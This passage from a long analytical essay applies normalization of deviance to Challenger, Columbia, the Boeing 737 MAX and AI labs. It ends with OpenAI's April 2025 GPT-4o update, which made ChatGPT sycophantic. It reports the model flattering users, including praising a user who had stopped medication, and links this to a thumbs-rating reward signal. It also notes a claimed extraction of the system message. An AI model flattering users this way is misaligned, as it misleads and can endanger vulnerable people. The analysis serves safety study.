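One of the four papers, from 2012, also raised questions about Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist at Duke University. It reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Two of its three experiments took place at the University of North Carolina, where Gino then worked. The third used a car insurer's mileage records, obtained through Ariely. In 2021 Simonsohn and colleagues published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper the same year. Ariely denies fabricating the data. Bazerman, who also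 co-wrote the paper, later wrote a book about the affair. City Journal's review of the book reports that the paper's false data seem to have come from two separate processes involving different people.

### Lies that grow with practice

Ariely also co-wrote a 2016 study of lying and the brain, which Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot led at University College London. The questions about the insurance records concern a different dataset and are no reason to doubt the data in this study.

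This study also used pennies, but this time the participants did the lying. Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* reports that 80 adults took part, 55 in the first experiment and 25 in the second. Each participant had a better view of a jar of money than their partner, who was secretly an actor, and advised the partner on how much it held. In some blocks of 60 rounds, the participant stood to earn more if the partner guessed too high, and believed the partner didn't know this.

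Advisers exaggerated by about £7 on average when doing so cost the partner money, and by about £13 when it benefited them both. In both cases the exaggeration grew over the 60 rounds, but it didn't grow when exaggerating would have cost the adviser money. In the second experiment, lies that helped only the adviser grew, while lies that helped only the partner did not. This suggests that self-interest drives the increase and makes boredom or fatigue an unlikely cause.

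Engelmann and Fehr (2016) call the increase in dishonesty "small but gradual" in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary in the same journal. Garrett and colleagues averaged the lies of all 55 people in each round, and these averages rose quite steadily. When the partner lost out, the correlation between round number and average dishonesty was 0.66. But averaging smooths away most of the differences between people and from round to round, so this correlation overstates how reliably any one person became more dishonest.

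Twenty-five of the advisers did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers focused on the amygdala, a region closely involved in emotion. It responded less to a lie of a given size later in the block than earlier. The more the response dropped from one round to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow.

One interpretation is that lying feels bad at first but people get used to it. Engelmann and Fehr think the results fit that account, but they want future studies to measure physical arousal and find out whether people are aware that their standards are slipping. Awareness is especially important for motivated blindness, because someone who deliberately tells bigger and bigger lies has not failed to notice anything.

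Lies don't always grow, either. The first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, a later paper, found a slight trend towards less dishonesty over time. The paper attributes this to a difference in pay. Garrett's participants were to receive the money from one randomly chosen round, while these participants earned money for every correct round and may have got used to the reward. The trend was exploratory, so it is weak evidence against the 2016 result. But if a detail of the pay scheme can reverse the direction, the effect is probably not very general.

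### From 25 cents to $2.50

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) also reports on people's own cheating, in four studies with several rounds each. Big Think quotes the researchers describing one experiment, in which participants solved problems for money and could cheat. In the first round, 50% cheated for 25 cents a problem. By the last round, the reward had risen to $2.50 and 60% cheated. In a comparison group that could cheat only in the last round, about 30% did.

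The gap is large, and the comparison is fair in that both groups faced the same final temptation. Welsh and colleagues attribute the slide to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to what they are doing. Someone who has excused a 25-cent lie can reuse that excuse for a bigger one.

But people in the gradual group had also seen that nothing bad happened when they cheated or had the chance to. Even a person with no moral feelings either way would become bolder after two rounds like that. At a company, the first explanation would be ethical drift. The second is closer to a calculated risk, based on the reasonable but sometimes mistaken assumption that what was safe before is still safe. We can't tell from the difference between 60% and 30% which explanation is right.

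Welsh and colleagues also prevented cheating in one experiment by having participants think about risk and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. However, a somewhat similar result has replicated poorly. In a 2008 experiment that Ariely co-authored, people who received a moral reminder claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who didn't. Later, 25 research teams repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants in total. The reminder made almost no difference in the main analysis, where people who received it claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles, according to the journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. The two prompts are different, so the newer one may still work, but one successful experiment isn't enough to base a policy on.

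### When a sudden offer tempts more people

The clearest evidence against the slippery slope comes from *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017). In all four of its experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had worked up to it gradually.

In the first experiment, players competed in an auction and could bribe a public official for an unfair advantage. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes a gradual and an abrupt route to the bribe. On the gradual route, a player could first invite the official to a banquet, which guaranteed an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then pay for a vacation, which guaranteed an advantage in all of them. On the abrupt route, the player could offer the vacation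 straight away. Both routes cost the same overall.

The Association for Psychological Science reports that players were much more likely to bribe the official when they had the abrupt route. Köbis and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second study, which added a third condition in which the second corrupt act was less severe than the first.

Köbis suggests that people may dislike being corrupt repeatedly, especially in quick succession, and prefer to get it over with. A player on the gradual route had to decide to bribe somebody twice. Each small step may make the next one easier, as Welsh and colleagues argue, but it also gives a person another chance to stop and think. Köbis's paper received badges for sharing its data and materials openly, so other researchers can check its numbers more easily than those of the 2009 study.

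These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the studies tested different situations. The players knew that a secret vacation for an official was a bribe, whereas a person looking at a jar of pennies can't be sure that an estimate of $14 is wrong. Small steps should mislead people most in ambiguous cases like the jar. Participants in the 2009 studies also judged somebody else's estimate, while those in the other studies decided whether to cheat, lie or bribe. Small steps could plausibly make wrongdoing easier to accept in one situation and harder in another. People differ too. *Crimes and misdemeanors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed, since a minor lapse seems to lead some people to worse ones and others to make up for it with good deeds.

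### How much weight ethical drift can bear

Experiments give moderate support to the idea that people's self-serving dishonesty can grow with repetition, at least over a short period and under some pay schemes. They give much less support to the idea that people who check others' work will accept a decline in standards if it happens slowly. The direct evidence for that was the penny-jar studies of 2009, which can no longer be relied on. The second idea matters more for AI labs, because an advisory panel that reviews a model before launch is checking other people's work. It could easily be true, but experiments have not established it.

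The experiments also deal with lying, cheating and bribery, while drift at an AI lab might involve none of them. A team that skips a study because it skipped the same one last time may have honest reasons each time. An hour-long laboratory experiment can't test whether the team's members would have accepted the final result if someone had proposed it at the start.

Unlike experiments, case histories cover years of decisions. Researchers can search the records of the Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, for example, for signs that a standard fell in stages. But investigators usually start from an accident and work backwards, so they find the small exceptions that contributed to it. They rarely investigate a company that made one exception, found it harmless and stopped there. Case histories can therefore show that standards slip gradually, but not how often small exceptions lead to this.

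Drift toward lower standards can be hard to tell from learning. An engineer who relaxes a rule after ten good results may be getting careless, or may have found out that the rule was too strict. The same is true of a lab that repeatedly revises its safety commitments. The difference is whether each change came with new evidence about the danger itself, or only with the observation that the last change had done no visible harm. That observation is still some evidence of safety, but it can miss serious risks. If an exception carries a 2% chance of disaster each time, a company could make it ten times and still have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing go wrong. Ten launches without a disaster would therefore rule out a very large risk, but not a 2% one.

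## Two aerospace disasters: Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's space shuttles flew 24 missions without losing a crew. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup to the first.

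People at NASA and Thiokol had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, traced how they came to accept the damage.

### How burned seals became acceptable

Nobody at NASA or Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn was a warning sign. A 1977 test had already shown that the joint bent open under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that year that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". They objected again in 1978 and 1979. Thiokol didn't think the problem was serious, and the basic design didn't change.

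| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | First burn on a ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not report it at the next top-level flight review |
| 1982 | Backup ring may not seal once the joint has opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Burns in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
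| January 1985 | Hot gas gets past the first ring in two joints between booster segments, after the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never seals and loses 0.171 inches; its backup burns too | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 limit left a margin of about 5% between the worst predicted erosion and the worst that an O-ring had survived in that test. By mid-1985 engineers had lowered their prediction to 0.070 inches, and then found a ring that had lost more than twice as much. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that this should have made him doubt the whole analysis. Mulloy replied that his team had found a specific cause, a leak test run at too low a pressure to catch a bad seal, and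 had raised the pressure.

This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but the stronger leak test blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and Mulloy agreed that such holes were the main cause of erosion.

A launch constraint was supposed to prevent the next flight until a problem was solved or there was good reason to think it wouldn't recur. Mulloy could impose and waive constraints, and the program's senior managers didn't know this one existed. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone marked the problem closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake.

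Details were also lost as information moved up to senior management. In February 1985, Thiokol concluded in an 18-page analysis that cold made leaks more likely. By the top-level review, the analysis had been reduced to a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. Headquarters did receive a briefing that August on every known case of erosion. The briefing's conclusion was that it was safe to keep flying, but the Rogers Commission thought the history it presented was alarming enough to require repairs before the next flight.

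The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared the reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to relax a little more. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because NASA and Thiokol were also learning about the danger as they got used to it. They ran tests on damaged rings, and in one of them a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

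### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to fill the gap as the joint opened. They had tested this the year before by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

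The Rogers Commission heard testimony about that evening's conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised against launching unless the rings were at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program, said he couldn't recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but added that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objections. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

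Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they could see that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers present decided to recommend launching. Back on the call, Kilminster said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

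Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. NASA had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal. Thiokol couldn't prove the boosters weren't ready, because cold joints had leaked before but none had failed completely. Under the usual rule, such inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

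Lund said he didn't notice the reversal until days later. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, which looks a lot like motivated blindness. However, ignoring the problem also threatened the company's interests. In July 1985, Boisjoly had warned that Thiokol might lose the contract to a competitor if it didn't fix the seals soon.

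Thiokol's objections also failed to reach the people with the final say. Around midnight Mulloy and his boss spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the argument over the seals, which Mulloy considered settled at his level. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters all testified that they never heard of the objections. The launch director added that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. He may well be right, but he said this after the disaster, and hindsight may have influenced his answer.

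### What the temperature records showed

During the call, someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F also had soot behind an O-ring. The seven flights with damage to their field joints, which connect the booster segments, had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. It is hard to see from these seven flights alone that cold mattered much.

The undamaged flights are evidence of a link between cold and damage, because all of them launched at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty should be left out because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them. If seven of the remaining 23 flights had damage for reasons unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest would all be among them is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 0.4%.

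The Commission's flight-by-flight table also allows some other comparisons:

| Flights and joints counted | Damage at 53–63°F | Damage at 66–81°F | Chance that all four cold flights would have damage if temperature didn't matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |
| Field joints, only flights after the stronger leak test became standard | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1% |
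| Field and nozzle joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11% |

All four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-test pressure for field joints, and the higher pressure might have caused the damage by itself. The second row therefore compares flights with the same pressure, and the cold ones still did much worse. The third row shows how easily an analyst could have missed the pattern. Nozzle joints often burned in warm weather too, so anyone who lumped all the joints together would have found a much weaker link between cold and damage.

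Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared the damaged and undamaged flights in this way, so they did miss something they could have found without new tests. But they might have learned only a limited amount from the comparison. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger launched, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and the records included damage but no disasters. Even if each of the four cold flights had carried a one-in-five chance of losing the crew, all four would have returned safely, as they did, 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Mulloy also had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

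The comparison could have shown that Thiokol's engineers had good reason to fear the cold. That should have been enough to delay the launch, even though the comparison couldn't have shown that Challenger would be lost.

### Drift or a deliberate gamble?

Diane Vaughan developed her idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, the managers mostly followed the rules, which officially allowed waivers, rather than breaking them to keep to a schedule. Each time they accepted a little more damage, they had an engineering argument for it, and the accepted amount became the baseline for the next review. By the night of the call, people at Marshall expected engineers to support their worries with numbers, and when they asked Boisjoly to quantify his, he said he couldn't.

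The main objection is that the managers knew they were taking a risk. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording covers both managers who took a calculated risk and managers who may not have recognized the danger.

In December 1982, NASA recorded in its list of critical parts that a leak in a booster joint would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. In early 1985, after hot gas had passed one of the O-rings sealing a joint, the booster manufacturer Thiokol wrote "accept risk" in its response. Two NASA officials said that their colleagues had approved a 1983 waiver of the requirement for a backup seal so that the next shuttle could fly, though the man who signed it denied this. A Thiokol engineer told the commission investigating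 the Challenger disaster that he had proposed closing the seal problem while his team was still working on it "because I was asked to do it."

On the other hand, many managers still trusted the backup ring after NASA had officially stopped relying on it. The official who signed the waiver recalled the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". If these people were sincere, they knew they were accepting a risk but greatly underestimated it.

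Vaughan's account therefore seems strongest for the years before the accident, when the damage built up slowly and each acceptance came with a technical argument. It explains the night before the launch less well, because everyone on the call knew that the launch would be the coldest yet and that Thiokol's engineers had advised against it. Drift can explain why the managers weren't more alarmed, but they still chose to go ahead.

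### Columbia, and learning the wrong lesson from luck

NASA reorganized its safety work after Challenger but lost another shuttle in a similar way on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that foam had come off the shuttle's external tank on more than 80% of the missions with usable photographs. NASA's design rules prohibited this, but the shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to treat the dents as damage to repair between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster, and NASA flew again before engineers had explained why it came off. The foam that hit Columbia on its last launch, three months later, came from the same part of the tank. While Columbia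 was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. The Board concluded that the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have revealed it.

The Board found that the causes of the Challenger disaster, including schedule pressure, reliance on past success and poor communication, had not gone away. This supports Vaughan's account, but not independently, because she contributed to the Board's report. The parallel is also imperfect, because Columbia's managers mostly believed that light foam couldn't break a wing, and they received no equivalent of Thiokol's advice not to launch.

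In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people respond to near misses, events that would have ended badly without some luck. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had made questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. All participants read about the same decisions, but the mission's outcome varied between success, failure and a near miss. They rated the manager about as favorably after a near miss as after a success, and more favorably than after a failure. Both students and people at NASA showed this pattern.

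In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm threatened. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive, even though the stated risk of damage was the same. They seemed to feel safer without believing the odds had changed.

The rover result is the more useful of the two for explaining drift, because the players already knew the odds and had nothing to learn from a safe outcome. But they risked only an imaginary rover, and a short game can't show how a team would react to a real near miss that it had months to investigate. The experiments also show only that people can mistake luck for good judgment, not that they accept slowly falling standards.

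### How Boeing employees certified a Boeing plane

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

Boeing wanted a rival to the Airbus A320neo, and updating the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently when its nose was high. Software called MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. At first, engineers intended it for rare maneuvers at high speed, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 they extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version also no longer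 checked the forces on the plane before acting, so one bad reading from a sensor that measures the angle of the nose to the oncoming air was enough to activate it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the MAX as safe, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Boeing paid these authorized representatives while they acted for the FAA. Delegation has an advantage because the people building a new plane usually know it best, but it also creates a conflict of interest.

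The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing was not legally required to share the result.

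In 2013 Boeing decided not to emphasize that MCAS was a new function, because emphasizing it could raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed. In 2016 another authorized representative asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, which is close to what happened in both crashes. The colleagues didn't properly address those concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA.

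The three episodes have different explanations. In 2012 and 2016 somebody saw a problem, but the regulator never heard of it. The 2013 decision about what to tell the regulator was deliberate, so neither blindness nor gradual drift explains it very well. The people who made it may still have thought MCAS was harmless.

The day before the first crash, the same plane's MCAS malfunctioned on a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut the system's power, and they landed safely. The captain reported some warning messages in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about a fix that might have saved them.

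### What Boeing's own survey found

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX, more than 520 of the people who did this delegated work took part in a Boeing survey. Among the authorized representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. At a 2019 hearing, Boeing's chief executive instead emphasized that 97% understood how to report it.

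These figures are worrying, but the survey measured what people felt, and it covered Boeing's delegated work in general, not just the MAX. It doesn't show whether pressure changed any particular safety finding. The FAA later opened two investigations into possible violations in the program, and Bloomberg linked them to undue pressure, according to a letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

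Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote its report after the two crashes, with some 600,000 pages of records to search, so the report may reflect both politics and hindsight. One of its longest stories is about Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, who warned his boss in June 2018 that exhausted workers were cutting corners and suggested halting production. When they met, Pierson said that the military would stop work in such a situation. According to Pierson, the boss replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Pierson may have been right about the factory, but the committee found no evidence that its problems caused either crash, so hindsight can make the exchange seem more relevant to the crashes than the evidence shows.

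In February 2024, nearly five years after the second crash, an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to set up published a further review of Boeing. It found that Boeing had reorganized its delegation unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere with people doing the FAA's work. This reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions, and that employees doubted they could report problems safely.

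### Does the same pattern exist at AI labs?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same kind of drift. They studied Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and identified four mechanisms that they also see at AI labs: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

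Labs probably do feel production pressure. But there is little evidence for the further claim that the burden of proof has shifted, as it did at NASA, so that people who want caution must win the argument. Three of the four works cited date from 2018 or earlier, before any lab had a product like ChatGPT to launch. OpenAI's cautious response to the unclear Astra results also shows that the reversal isn't universal.

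The argument about past success may apply even more strongly to AI than to the shuttle. NASA kept flying much the same joint, so engineers could learn something about the next flight from each one. A new AI model can have abilities that no earlier model had, so a lab that relies on the safe release of its last model is using weaker evidence than NASA did. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for fresh evidence of safety each time.

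Claims of structural secrecy at AI labs rely mainly on public statements by safety researchers who left. They know things that outsiders don't, but people who leave unhappy are more likely to speak up than those who stay or leave content. NASA's communication failures are much easier to establish, because investigators could question everyone on the prelaunch call under oath and ask senior managers what they had heard.

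The comparison with Boeing is most natural on oversight, since AI developers largely evaluate their own models. The FAA had decades of experience and the legal power to ground planes, but it delegated some of its work to Boeing. AI companies have never faced a regulator with comparable expertise, so "erosion" doesn't quite describe their situation, and their oversight may be weaker than Boeing's was.

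A more general problem is that Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters. They acknowledge this, explaining that only such cases have been thoroughly investigated, and that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. They take this as support for their argument, but it also makes the four mechanisms less useful as a warning. Suppose every organization heading for disaster has all four, but so do 90% of those that are not. Finding all four at a lab would then multiply the odds of disaster by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

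AI also lacks an agreed safety norm to deviate from. When gas first burned an O-ring, engineers could compare the damage with a clear expectation of no damage at all. The test pilot's ten-second response was alarming partly because the guideline was four seconds. Nobody has set an accepted limit on how often an AI model may deceive its testers, or how much it may help a would-be hacker, before a company must hold it back. The closest equivalents are the safety thresholds that labs write for themselves. Outsiders can check whether a lab keeps to its thresholds, but a lab that committed to very little could take large risks without deviating from its commitments. Barkett and colleagues argue that the lack of an agreed norm makes the danger worse, because ordinary industry practice becomes the standard. They may be right, but without such a norm their theory is also harder to test.

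The direction of a lab's revisions to its safety rules can help distinguish learning from drift. Learning should sometimes make the rules stricter, while drift should loosen them over time, especially after a rival launches something. Labs publish many of these revisions, so anyone can put them in order and compare them with events. But many revisions will fit both explanations, because labs tend to learn most about a model's dangers just before they release it, when they also feel the most pressure from competitors.

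## OpenAI's release of an over-agreeable ChatGPT in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

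Outsiders know more about this release decision than about most because OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, and admitted that launching was "the wrong call". That November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

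### What OpenAI changed

An update like this one combines many small changes that engineers first test separately. During reinforcement learning, several "reward signals" score the model's answers, and the model learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

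ChatGPT's system message, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer said on X that the system message launched with the update had unintended effects. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the message, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe".

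### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. The winner was a version that staff called HH.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for HH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
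| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, how often people used ChatGPT | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some felt it was "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy test | | None in the launch process |

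OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test even though it had foreseen the risk. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made any of that work part of its launch checks. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on one but hadn't finished it.

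OpenAI had also received a stranger warning in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of distress.

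It is less clear what the expert testers told the decision-makers. OpenAI wrote that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

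Both accounts could be true. A team can discuss a problem on Slack without putting that word in the feedback that executives read, in which case they never received some of the information. But the employees were speaking months after the failure became famous, and Fischhoff's experiments are a reason to be careful with such memories. The dated messages would settle most of this. For now, it seems likely that at least a few people had identified the right problem before the launch, but it is uncertain whether anyone with the power to stop it heard them.

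### How the numbers outranked the doubt

Of the five questions, the one about the burden of proof has the clearest answer. OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold back an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Safety tests could block a launch, but concerns about personality could not, so the testers had to justify their unease against the positive results. Boisjoly was in a similar position at Thiokol when people at Marshall asked for figures and he had none. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was letting the test results override these "vibe checks".

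The numbers were also weaker evidence against flattery than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased, so HH would have done well in the A/B test whether it was an excellent assistant or a flatterer.

Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose 50,000 people had tried the new version and another 50,000 had kept the old one. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 35 people in the first group. If all 35 stopped using ChatGPT because of the update, the share of users returning would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. If about half of users return on a given day, chance alone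 would typically shift the gap between the groups by around 0.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

People who were doing badly might have come back more often. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a rise in daily returns could include people who were doing badly.

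### Was it an honest mistake?

There is a fairly good case that OpenAI's decision to launch was reasonable. Testers who complain about tone may be expressing a personal preference, and the measured results were positive. OpenAI could also undo a launch in about a day, which NASA could not, so it was more reasonable for OpenAI to go ahead on uncertain evidence.

Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, accepts part of this defence. It is harder to predict the effects of a personality change than what could go wrong if a model gives out specific harmful information. Hullman also doubts that experts' impressions of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about an update's risk. Judging the decision to ignore the testers requires knowing how often they had disliked earlier updates that turned out fine, and that figure is missing here. The decision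 was reckless if they rarely objected, but sensible if they objected every time.

Later research suggests that "tone" was the wrong name for the problem. In a study of sycophantic chatbots published in *Science* in March 2026, changing the tone while keeping the content the same made no difference to the results, according to Fortune (2026). An executive who heard only that the tone had changed may therefore have heard about something fairly harmless. But a strange tone can also be a sign that the content has changed, so OpenAI could have checked whether HH agreed with false statements more often than the previous version.

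The defence doesn't explain why that check wasn't already routine. OpenAI knew about sycophancy in general and was uncertain only about this update, and a test can reduce that kind of uncertainty. Hullman suspects that the company may not have wanted to acknowledge how many people used ChatGPT for emotional support, because this didn't fit its image of itself as a builder of superhuman reasoning machines. That would be motivated blindness with status as the motive, but Hullman is guessing at what people were thinking. OpenAI's own explanation is that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been much less common a year earlier.

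The company also had a financial stake. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and four employees said that HH did well on it. The figure that favoured the launch was therefore also a measure of commercial success. But staff with nothing to gain might also have trusted a favourable trial over a vague feeling. Neither account names the people who approved the launch, so it is hard to say what any of them stood to gain. Georgetown Law listed their identity among its open questions that July.

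The launch itself seems best described as a calculated risk. The people who approved it heard the testers' objection, weighed it against the favourable numbers and went ahead. They probably underestimated the risk, partly because they had no test for it and possibly because the testers' message lost detail before it reached them. Self-serving bias may have made the numbers look more conclusive than they were, but that can't be confirmed from the public record.

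### The rollback, and what replaced HH

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

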